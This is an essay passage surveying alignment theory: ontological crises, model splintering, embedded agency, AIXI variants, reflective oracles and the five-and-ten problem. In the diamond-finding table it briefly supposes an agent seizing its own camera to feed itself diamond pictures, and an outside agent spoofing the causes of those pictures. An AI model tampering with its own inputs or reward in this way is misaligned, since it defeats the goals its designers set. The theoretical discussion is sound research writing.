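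In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that these are several problems under one name. Some changes of model come with a *bridge law*, a statement that connects a term of the old theory with terms of the new one. "A carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons" is such a law, and an agent that learned it could translate its goal fairly easily. Moving to quantum physics is harder because it requires a new understanding of how things behave, not just a division into smaller parts. Some goals also turn out to refer to nothing, such as finding your sister when you never had one.

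### Looking for diamonds in the new model

Arbital considers several ways to find diamonds in a model whose contents nobody knows in advance.

| Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Make the agent want to see pictures of diamonds | It can take over its own camera and show itself pictures. |
| Look inside the programs that best predict its inputs | There is no general rule for getting from an arbitrary program to the objects it represents. |
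| Fix the basic vocabulary beforehand, as with type-6 atoms | The real world may not be made of those things. |
| Use a map with several levels, such as wings for aircraft design and atoms for chemistry | Arbital knew of no theory of probability for such maps, which a utility function over them would need. |
| Allow only hypotheses in a readable language of causes and categories | The best hypothesis may still describe the world only by simulating some other program. If it doesn't, the designer still has to identify the right category. |
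| Search the model for whatever fits a description of carbon | The designer has to guess how the model will represent carbon, and more than one thing may fit. |
| Look for the cause of pictures of diamonds | A picture has many causes, and a powerful agent elsewhere might arrange to look like the most probable one. |
| Ask the programmers | The agent has to find the programmers in the new model too. |

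Searching by description can also settle a question of value without anyone noticing. Arbital's example describes a thing made from six each of three kinds of smaller things and bonded to four others like it. The smaller things are presumably electrons, protons and neutrons, so carbon-14 doesn't fit the description. Neither does carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of the carbon in an ordinary diamond.

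The programmers could instead inspect the model after every change. According to Arbital, this might work for a limited system whose model changes slowly enough for people to follow. But the model may change well before the agent discovers new physics, for example if the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Kosoy suggests that a utility function should carry its own ontology, which would avoid repeated translation, but the agent would still need to connect that ontology to its beliefs.

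An anonymous commenter on the article objects that the problem is an artefact of the example. Diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, which nobody would try with a realistic goal. A realistic system would have to learn what a "programmer" is from experience, and it could use the same method again when its model of physics changed. The commenter adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made the same response. The objection seems right about hand-written definitions, but it assumes that the system learned the intended concept. If the system had learned "whatever people label as a diamond", relearning would carry that mistake into the new model. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it.

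### Two kinds of water

A similar case comes from a discussion of Soares's views on AI goals. An agent sets out to make a lot of watery stuff, then learns that hydrogen comes in two kinds: protium, which has no neutron and makes *light water*, and deuterium, which has one and makes *heavy water*. Different parts of the agent might want different kinds, so that it keeps undoing its own work. It might instead reflect on its values and make only heavy water, or put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into light. One participant understood Soares to think that very capable agents tend to stop working against themselves. That view doesn't determine which of the other two outcomes they reach.

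Putnam's example of water doesn't settle whether heavy water counts as water either. If "water" refers to whatever was in the samples the agent first encountered, those samples contained both kinds of hydrogen, since about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium. The agent may do better to ask what it wanted water for. Heavy water is useful in some nuclear reactors, but a person who drank nothing else would eventually fall ill.

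The same participant suggested that it may be arbitrary whether we say that the agent changed its goal or changed its mind about what the goal had referred to. Suppose one agent is 90% sure that its goal was heavy water and 10% sure that it was light water. Another is certain that it values both, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the value of each kind rises with the logarithm of the amount, both agents maximize

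0.9 log(heavy) + 0.1 log(light),

and both divide their resources 90 to 10. But a second participant noted that an uncertain agent might avoid irreversible steps in case it could still find out what the goal was supposed to mean. The agent with fixed weights has nothing to find out, so it wouldn't wait for an answer. If a designer is available to explain what they meant, the distinction matters a great deal.

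### What people do

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains ordinary objects, people and pets. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of objects, which the new model doesn't provide. A crash is fairly harmless. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 ranking in which the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave the highest danger rating to a crisis that adds a lot of noise to the agent's utility function. The agent would go on acting, and people would have difficulty detecting the change.

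People have learned particle physics and can still act on their preferences. Dai thinks this is because they never really changed their model of the world. In daily life they divide the world into themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and their preferences apply to these. In this model, another person's pain is like a label attached to that person. When people need physics, they use it to improve a particular prediction and leave the rest of the model alone, so they can respond to someone's pain without first working out which movements of particles amount to pain.

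Dai thinks this is clever but doubts it would work in a future where people could copy themselves or merge into group minds. One reader asked what would happen to the principle of giving everyone's views equal weight. In a town of 100 voters, someone who made 100 copies of herself would control 101 of the 200 votes. Dai suggests there may be no translation of our values principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness, in which case some nihilism might be justified. Another reader thought the problem was that there are too many acceptable translations.

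LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai isn't convinced, because a world of people and matter is very similar to a world of gods, people and matter, with the number of gods reduced to zero. A reader replied that the effect on a person's choices could still be large. If avoiding God's displeasure always came first, the believer would in practice have ignored everything else unless God cared about it, and would now have to weigh those other considerations for the first time. A small change in the model can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, so Dai's measure of a crisis's severity seems incomplete.

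One of Dai's readers also denied that people need to translate anything. The reader argued that the world produces a person's mental map and the map produces a judgement of value, so the two processes together already assign a value to the world. This is true, but any mistakes in the map affect that value. The agent that wanted an apricot on a plate would value a good photograph of one just as much, because the photograph would produce the same map and so the same judgement.

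### When the high level changes

Demski and Garrabrant offer a more hopeful account of why people cope. They suggest that everything humans value exists only in *high-level models*, which contain things like tables and chairs. Since people never defined their values in terms of atoms, they can keep those values when physicists revise their theories. The history of diamonds fits this account well, since jewellers didn't have to change their prices when physicists discovered the nucleus or quarks.

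The two levels aren't entirely independent, though. Some people hear that the world is only atoms and feel that love or free will has no place in it. Arbital treats this as an ontology identification problem, because those people can't find what they value in the new description. They may be making a mistake, but their new beliefs about the low level have still disturbed their values. Demski and Garrabrant admit in a footnote that they would like to be able to say what happens to values if the high level itself changes radically.

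Such changes do happen. In *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides, Armstrong gives the example of someone who was Croatian, a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These loyalties could coexist until Yugoslavia's ruling communist party collapsed in 1990 and Croatia declared independence in 1991. Someone who had felt strongly about all three then had to work out what they had been loyal to, even though no physical theory had changed. Demski and Garrabrant's claim therefore explains why people's values have survived new theories of matter, but it gives little reason to expect those values to survive new kinds of people or societies.

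In 2020 Armstrong introduced the term *model splintering* for cases where a concept or goal works well in one imperfect model and becomes ambiguous in the next. He wanted a theory of this change that didn't require a perfect model. His sequence of posts *Generalised models* develops the mathematics. He defines a model as a set of features, the environments in which it applies, and probabilities that connect some features with others. A *refinement* of a model covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. A goal splinters if it has several natural translations into the refined model and they disagree.

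Suppose a sorting machine has to count red objects, and every red object it has seen was smooth. After it has seen 100 of them, "count the red things" and "count the smooth things" give the same answer. Then a furry red object arrives, and the two counts are 101 and 100. The definition depends on the word "natural", because "count the red things except this one" also fits everything the machine saw before the furry object arrived. Armstrong admits that this part is loose. Lewis tried to solve the same difficulty with natural properties, and later work on latent variables shared by two models approaches it statistically.

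Armstrong also shows how a series of reasonable steps can hide an ambiguity. The machine learns its job from red cubes and blue eggs, but it notices only colour. It moves to a warehouse that also contains red eggs and keeps counting red things, even after it learns to notice shape. If it had noticed shape from the start, it would have seen that "red" and "cube" fitted its training equally well. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the original training situation, not just the previous translation.

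A reader objected that this treats two kinds of failure as one. A program that learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs may misclassify a white cat even though its model hasn't changed. The distinction matters because a designer could prevent this kind of failure by controlling where the program operates, and the other kind by controlling how its model changes. Armstrong replied that a remedy for either might help with both, and he was most interested in what an agent could do by itself once it suspected a problem.

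His main suggestion is that an agent should become more cautious, or ask people what they want, when its goal splinters. AIXI would have no reason to do this, because it would treat a move from classical to quantum physics as just another change in the weights of its programs. Asking should work when people know the answer but have never had to state it, as is presumably true of the machine's owner and furry red objects. *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that most examples in this literature are of this kind, and that it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them. The Yugoslav in 1991 might not have had an answer, and an agent that asked him would have had to wait for him to decide.

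## Putting the agent inside its own model of the world (from 2012)

The agent in de Blanc's corridor switched to a correct model, which it could easily hold because the corridor had only five cells. But an agent that is part of its world may have no correct model to switch to. The assumption of containment, that an agent can hold a true model of the whole world including itself, already failed for the robot on the nine-cell floor because its memory was too small.

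Learning theorists often make a weaker assumption called *realizability*, that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. AIXI satisfies it whenever the environment is computable, since every program is one of its hypotheses. But this makes AIXI larger than any environment it considers. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers a finite version. If it runs 1,000 programs for up to 1,000 steps each before every prediction, it may need a million steps per turn, and so may any world that contains it. Each of its hypotheses stops at 1,000 steps, so it gives zero probability to every world in which it could exist.

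### What survives without a true hypothesis

Losing realizability does less damage to prediction than one might expect. A *Bayesian mixture* averages the predictions of its hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. We can measure its errors in bits: if it gave probability p to what then happens, it loses log₂(1/p), which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence of observations is a sum, to which each hypothesis h contributes its prior times the probability it gave the sequence. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

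loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + log₂(1/prior(h)).

If h has a prior of 1/1,024, the mixture's total log loss is therefore at most 10 bits greater than h's, however long the sequence is. The derivation doesn't require h to be true, so even if all the hypotheses are false, the mixture still predicts almost as well as the best of them.

Nothing similar follows for hidden variables. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, but the coin is actually fair. The mixture's total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 1 bit. But each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1. Later tails will be ten ahead, and the agent will be just as confident of the opposite, and these reversals will continue forever.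 An agent whose goal depended on which kind of coin it had would keep reversing its estimate of how well things were going.

Good predictions don't guarantee good actions either. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 a day by staying in its corner. It assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that leaving would earn it 0 a day forever, and 1% to the true hypothesis that leaving would earn it 1 a day. It expects 0.01 a day from leaving, so it stays. Both hypotheses predict the same observations while it stays, so it loses no bits in prediction but earns only half of what it could. The robot's hypotheses include the true one, so even realizability doesn't guarantee good actions.

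### An agent that its world computes

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring tried to remove the boundary between agent and environment entirely, in two steps. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, which can rewrite them. The agent proposes its own next program, but the environment determines what that program will be. A separate machine with unlimited power still does the agent's computing. In the second step, the environment does the computing too, so the agent has only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

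Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, both code and data. The designer chooses the first contents, π₁, from all programs of at most l bits, and the best choice is

π* = arg max(π₁) V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)].

Here ρ is a probability distribution over what the world will turn the agent into next, u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The formula for AIXI takes a maximum at every turn because the agent chooses again each time, whereas this one takes a single maximum, before anything has happened. After that, the world's probabilities determine what happens, and the formula contains no actions.

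Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that follow fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a patch of cells, and u is 1 as long as one part of it, its "heart", keeps a certain pattern. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose one starting patch has a 10% chance of losing its heart at each step and another has a 4% chance. Their hearts last 10 and 25 steps on average, so the designer should choose the second patch. That patch need not contain any representation of u. The agent may drift away from its original cells. The designer may also use a different u, such as the number of live cells on the whole grid.

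Since the world's behavior can depend on the agent's code, no agent is best in every world. For every agent, there is a world that always gives it a score of 0 and gives all other agents 1. The designer compares starting programs by their results, so the problem of an agent having to predict its own calculations disappears, and the best program may or may not reason about itself.

The difficulty is that the comparison happens outside the world. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that only whatever defines the first program, such as the programmers, genuinely chooses, and that the programmers are part of the world too. Soares objects that someone has to supply ρ, which already contains our beliefs about the environment, so the formula does little to explain how an agent inside the world could arrive at such beliefs. Both points seem right, but the formula is still useful for people who build a machine,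 since they do choose its first program and have to rely on their own beliefs when they do. It describes their problem quite well but barely addresses the problem the machine itself faces.

### Bridging physics and experience

In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger calls it an open problem to design a reasoner that can form beliefs about a world containing it. Such a reasoner would treat itself, its data and its hypotheses as made of the same physical stuff as everything else it reasons about. Bensinger contrasts this with *Cartesian* reasoners such as AIXI.

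A naturalized reasoner needs *bridge hypotheses*, which link its experiences to its physical picture. The robot on the nine-cell floor might have a physical hypothesis about dust, light and a camera in one corner. To test it, the robot has to know which event in that picture it experiences as "fifth bit: dirty". One bridge hypothesis identifies the experience with a voltage in the memory, and another with the signal in the camera's cable. If somebody cuts the cable, the two may predict different experiences for the robot.

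It is unclear whether bridges should form a separate category. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses* argues against drawing a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridges, since a robot that learns more about its own wiring should be able to move that line. One reader answered that a physical layer is too useful to give up, and that something will always have to connect it to perception. Another reader had studied a formalism without this division, in which the agent starts with an innate model that already contains the bridging rules, though whoever writes that model still has to work out those rules.

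The best-known symptom of a missing bridge is the *anvil problem*, in which an agent like AIXI fails to see that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end its thinking. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that a computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object, so its surroundings could affect it other than through its inputs.

A defender of AIXI can reply that some of its programs simulate a physical world and print whatever arrives at one particular computer in it. AIXI could learn to favour such a program by noticing that its inputs change whenever someone tampers with that computer. This is a good reply about perception. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* accepts a similar point about learning, and complains only that the model doesn't capture what the paper is looking for. But in AIXI's formula the actions enter the simulated world from outside. However badly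 the anvil damages the simulated computer, AIXI still plans as if it would go on choosing the best available action. It can give some probability to its inputs stopping, since a program may stop printing. But as long as AIXI is running, every hypothesis that predicted an earlier stop has been wrong.

Soares divides the task into two problems, induction (learning about the world from inside it) and interaction (achieving goals there). Each requires specifying the possible environments, how to score the agent in each one, and how much weight each one gets. Solomonoff, whose prediction method AIXI uses, could specify all three for a predictor outside its environment. The possible environments are all programs, the predictor is scored by the bits it loses, and shorter programs get more weight. For a predictor inside its environment, most programs are irrelevant because they don't contain it,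 and nobody has precisely defined what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. Scoring is also unclear, because an agent might improve its predictions by building a new sensor or by making its surroundings duller, and it isn't obvious whether either should count as learning.

To illustrate the problem of interaction, Soares describes a game with a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or enter a code that releases all ten. Finding the code takes an enormous calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. If one agent has the code stored in memory and another has to calculate it, both can enter the same code, but the first gets ten prizes and the second gets none because its calculation gives off too much heat. In the standard framework, the environment receives only the agent's actions and not its heat, so the two agents must get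 the same reward.

### Two robots with one memory

Suppose a factory builds two identical cleaning robots and puts them on two identical floors, left and right. Dust has always fallen in the same places on both floors, so the robots' memories are identical. Tonight somebody will empty a bag of dust onto the left floor. Even a robot that knew a complete description of the world, including the bag, both robots and the position of every grain, would not know whether to expect the dust on its own floor, because the description doesn't identify either robot as "me".

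In this description, "the left robot's camera" and "the right robot's camera" each refer to a particular camera, but "my camera" does so only when a particular robot uses the phrase. The philosopher David Lewis made the same point in 1979 with two gods who know every fact about their world, though neither knows which of the two he is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

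The same is true of "my reward". If the left robot's counter shows 10 and the right robot's shows 0, a utility function over world states can give this state 10 for the left counter, 0 for the right or 10 for the sum. It can't score "my counter", because the same state would need two different scores. To do that, the function needs a place in the world as a second input. A goal such as "as little dirt as possible on both floors" doesn't need this input. But if the same movement closes the bag on the left and opens another on the right, a robot with that goal still has to know where it is to act well.

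AIXI avoids the question because each of its programs prints the inputs of one agent. A program that simulates both floors has to specify which camera's input to print. If describing the left camera takes 5 bits and the right one 8, AIXI will assign eight times as much probability to being on the left. This ratio depends on how the programming language describes positions, which doesn't seem to be evidence about where anyone is. Bensinger lists such cases among the unsolved parts of naturalized induction.

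### Agents that predict each other

Two AIXIs in the same world have a further problem that better wiring diagrams wouldn't solve. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it can't accurately model a game against another AIXI, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015).

Game theorists had met the same difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied endlessly repeated games in which each player acts optimally on their beliefs. They proved that if each player gives some probability to the strategies the others are actually using, play will approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. That probability is called a *grain of truth*. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also includes the best responses of players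 who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of how easily this fails. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. One set of strategies consists of those that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who is unsure which of these the opponent is using does best with a strategy from the same set. If we add "copy the opponent's last move" to the set, the best response may fall outside it. Adding that response changes what the other player should do, which may require another addition, and so on.

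Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Each query specifies a program, an input and a number p, and the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

This last rule prevents a paradox. Take a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite. If the oracle always returns "yes", the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. Always returning "no" fails in the same way. If the oracle returns "yes" 60% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle should always have returned "no". But if it returns "yes" exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability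 exactly 1/2, and the rule allows any answer.

Leike and colleagues give both agents and environments access to the same oracle. The resulting set of strategies includes every computable one and the best responses of agents that consider every strategy in the set possible, so an agent can assign positive probability to others as powerful as itself. This solves the grain of truth problem, but agents that don't know which game they are playing can still get stuck like the robot in its corner. In one of the paper's examples, two players choose heads or tails each round. The first wins if their choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and wins a third of the time. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern, but its prior makes any change look disastrous, so it keeps playing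 heads.

An agent that uses *Thompson sampling* avoids this by picking a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acting for a while as if it were true. The robot in its corner would then leave about once in every hundred draws and discover the better income. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents approach an equilibrium even in an unknown game. But the robot would also leave its corner in a world where leaving brings 0 forever. By their standard of success, which is based only on what the agent can still achieve, the ruined robot would be acting optimally.

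The oracle is also more realistic than it sounds, because Leike and colleagues describe a search that gradually finds one. The search guesses answers to the first few queries and checks them by running the programs for a limited number of steps. It then adds queries and precision, and backtracks whenever the answers conflict. Every answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has. Functions that can be approximated this way are called *limit computable*. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not limit computable, but that for any chosen margin, there is a limit computable version that comes within that margin of the best expected reward.

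This still requires unlimited computation, and the extra computing power comes from an oracle outside the world. The agent and the environment are equal because both can consult the oracle, but no finite part of the environment could be the oracle. The robot on the floor, for example, can't store it in nine bits. So the construction shows that agents can consistently predict one another, but it is much less informative about an agent that has to fit inside what it predicts.

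### Joint AIXI

A more direct way to put AIXI into its own model is to let it predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this *joint AIXI*. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as given and predict only the *percepts* (observations and rewards), while joint AIXI's hypotheses predict the whole alternating sequence of actions and percepts. The agent conditions this prediction on each action it might take and picks the one with the highest expected rewards. Researchers usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no proof of this.

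Joint AIXI isn't computable in the way its hypotheses are, so none of them describes how it chooses. Since little is known about the actions it will take, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. In their simple test environment, each action is 0 or 1, and the reward is the same digit. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. The probability it gives the correct reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. If that amount were 0.1, then after fifty such occasions the predictor would have given the whole run of correct rewards a probability of at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Its loss in bits therefore grows without limit, while ordinary AIXI's predictor loses only a fixed number of bits in this environment.

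The bound for Bayesian mixtures doesn't prevent this, because it applies to hypotheses about the whole sequence, and "the reward copies the action" predicts only the rewards, not the actions. Suppose one hypothesis combines this rule with the claim that the actions are fair coin tosses, and another predicts the next ten actions correctly. The second hypothesis's weight relative to the first grows by a factor of 1,024, whatever it implies about the rewards that follow.

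| Claim | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn the copying rule | proof | an adversary picks the actions, and no program could generate them |
| Its loss can exceed that of AIXI's predictor by any amount | proof | the same |
| A normalized version learns every deterministic environment | proof | the interaction never ends |
| The normalized version also learns environments with chance | open, and they doubt it | |
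| AIXI's predictor can likewise do much worse than the joint one | conjecture | |
| Joint AIXI itself behaves badly | open | |

*Normalizing* deals with hypotheses that stop printing. Suppose the predictor gives 0.7 to a reward of 1 and 0.05 to a reward of 0, leaving 0.25 for no further output. Dividing both by their sum, 0.75, raises the probability of a reward of 1 to about 0.93. Together, the first and third results imply that the failure is milder than it looks. The normalized predictor learns the copying rule even against the adversary, so the original predictor's probability for the wrong reward must shrink towards zero. The original predictor does keep overestimating the chance that the sequence will end.

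Joint AIXI may also never choose the actions that cause the trouble. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. None of their theorems concerns an agent that damages its own hardware, so the anvil problem remains an informal argument. They think the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle resolves the problems they study, because its hypotheses cover its own actions. But they consider its unlimited computation a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

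### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues also have the agent predict its own actions, but they choose the hypotheses so that one of them can be true. Each hypothesis is a *universe*, which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent revises its beliefs after every action as well as every percept, so its own actions can be evidence about the world.

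An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicted its own behaviour, but it kept its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its inventors also had to assume that its hypotheses included its own policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to satisfy that assumption. Meulemans and colleagues use such oracles too, and they prove the existence of an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. If the true universe has a positive prior, the agent's predictions of itself and of others eventually become accurate. The agent must also give every possible action a positive probability, because otherwise it would face the same difficulty as Jeffrey's agent with acts of probability 0.

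Connecting the two sets of beliefs matters most when agents resemble each other. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent is 80% sure that its opponent is a copy that will make the same move, and otherwise expects the opponent to cooperate or defect with equal probability. It also thinks it is equally likely to make either move itself. If it treats its own move as evidence about the opponent's, it expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7 points from cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 from defecting. If it didn't, it would put the opponent's chance of cooperating at 50% either way, and would expect 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues consider the first calculation the rational one for an embedded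 agent. Many decision theorists would disagree, because the agent's move doesn't cause the copy's.

Including the agent in the universe also complicates the idea of a true model. In the dualistic picture, the environment does not depend on the agent's initial beliefs. Here the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so designers who change the prior may also change which universe the agent has to learn.

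Each universe is still a set of probabilities for one agent's actions and percepts. The hypotheses are written from that agent's position, much as in the joint models of Baltieri and colleagues, so "my sensor" has a referent from the start. The reward is also one of the percepts. If an apricot and a photograph of one would lead to the same actions and percepts with the same probabilities, they count as a single universe in this theory, and a goal about apricots can't depend on which one is present.

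## The embedded agency account and choosing from inside the world (from 2018)

An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else may already know what it will do before it chooses. It is then hard to see what it is comparing when it compares its options. The designer of the nine-cell floor avoided this problem by assuming separation, which puts the agent's choice outside the world and makes outcomes a function of actions. Demski and Garrabrant put the problem first in their account of embedded agency, which began as a series of illustrated posts in late 2018 and became a paper in 2019.

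### Alexei and Emmy

Alexei, an informal version of AIXI, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows how each one would respond to any buttons he pressed. He never has to think about himself, because none of these games contains him.

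Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties that set agents like her apart.

| Property | Alexei | Emmy | Assumption it denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No well-defined inputs and outputs | has a screen and a controller | the world can reach her by any route, and may contain copies of her | separation, outside evaluator |
| Smaller than the environment | holds every possible game in his head | cannot hold a detailed model of her world | containment |
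| Can reason about and improve itself | treats himself as an unchanging atom | can predict and alter her own thinking | separation, outside evaluator |
| Made of the same kind of parts as the environment | consists of different stuff from the game | has parts that can break, change or work against each other | separation, outside evaluator |

None of the four directly rules out complete states, settled reference or stable vocabulary. Emmy's size does make her vocabulary less secure, because she has to think in terms of tables and chairs, and a better model may not include them. But Alexei could have the same problem. Arbital's diamond maximizer was outside its environment and still couldn't find diamonds in its new physics. So being embedded explains only about half of what is wrong with the designer's formula.

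Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting problems into four areas, which they warn are heavily entangled. *Decision theory* covers how to choose without a function from actions to outcomes. *Embedded world-models* covers how to think about a world larger than oneself, including what to do in an ontological crisis. *Robust delegation* covers how to make successors that pursue one's goals, and includes wireheading and the search for stable pointers to value. *Subsystem alignment* covers how to keep an agent's parts from pursuing goals of their own. This last area has no counterpart among the six assumptions, which all presuppose one agent with one goal.

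### A function with one value

"Choose the action whose world scores best" has the form

a* = arg max(a) U(w(a)),

where w(a) is the world that would result from action a. With two actions, the rule needs two worlds to compare. Alexei has them, because the game returns a result for any buttons he might press. Emmy's world contains only the action she actually takes. A complete description of it would supply one row of a table that needs two, and nothing in the description would say how to fill in the other.

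In the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the post that covers this part of the account, Abe Dillon objected that outcomes depend on actions by definition, since an agent that can't influence its environment isn't an agent. He added that Windows behaves the same when it runs on a virtual machine inside Linux. He is right that Emmy's actions have effects, but it's hard to see how she can work out the effects of an action she won't take, using a description of the world that includes her. Windows doesn't have this problem because it doesn't choose actions by predicting the computer it runs on.

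### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose Emmy can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. This *five-and-ten problem* comes from a 2013 technical note by Benya Fallenstein. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the five, and tries to work out what the ten would bring by ordinary conditional probability, she gets

P(gets $10 | takes the ten) = P(gets $10 and takes the ten) / P(takes the ten) = 0/0.

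Jeffrey's agent had the same trouble with acts of probability 0, but this failure is easy to notice because the calculation returns no number. An agent that reasons by logical proof can instead get a definite answer that leads it to take the wrong bill.

Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent, A, spends some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

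"if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. This looks sensible, since the agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five.

To see why, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

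1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and returns 5.
2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is true too. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can go through steps 1 to 3 itself, since it has both programs' code. It therefore proves the sentence "if P has a proof, then P".
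5. By *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that proves "if P has a proof, then P" also proves P.
6. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Step 5 is surprising because it turns a conditional statement about P into a proof of P. It uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P". Suppose L had a proof. The system would then prove "if L has a proof, then P". It would also prove that L has a proof, because it can check proofs, and so it would prove P. By step 4, if P has a proof, then P. So if L has a proof, then P. This is what L states, and we have now proved it, so L has a proof and P follows.

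Everything the agent proves here is true. It takes the five because it has proved that the ten would bring nothing, and the proof is valid because it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and the agent can't escape it by thinking more. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes the same loop more informally. An agent becomes sure of its action before acting, and then knows that if it did anything else, something terrible would happen. This is true only because the agent won't do anything else, but knowing it can be enough to make the agent act as it expected.

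Several readers wondered why the same argument doesn't prove that the agent takes the ten. Demski answered that the program needs a proof to take the five but takes the ten by default. Suppose the agent had a proof of the opposite sentence, "if A = 10 then U = 10, and if A = 5 then U = 0". It would take the ten only if it didn't also find a proof favouring the five. The two proofs together would rule out both actions, which is a contradiction, but the system can't prove that it will never produce a contradiction. So it can't complete the same argument for the ten.

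The agent could instead search through proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that ranks the two actions. In a universe this simple, it takes the ten, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But suppose someone replaces the universe with a complicated program that always gives the same results as the simple one. Proving what that program does takes a long proof, while a spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't depend on the program's details.

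Self-fulfilling proofs can still arise when the agent's search is limited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. The program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two copies meet, each search can succeed only if the other does. Once the limit on proof length is high enough, both searches succeed and both copies cooperate. So whether a self-fulfilling proof helps or harms depends on what the agent does when it finds one.

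### Imagining what one won't do

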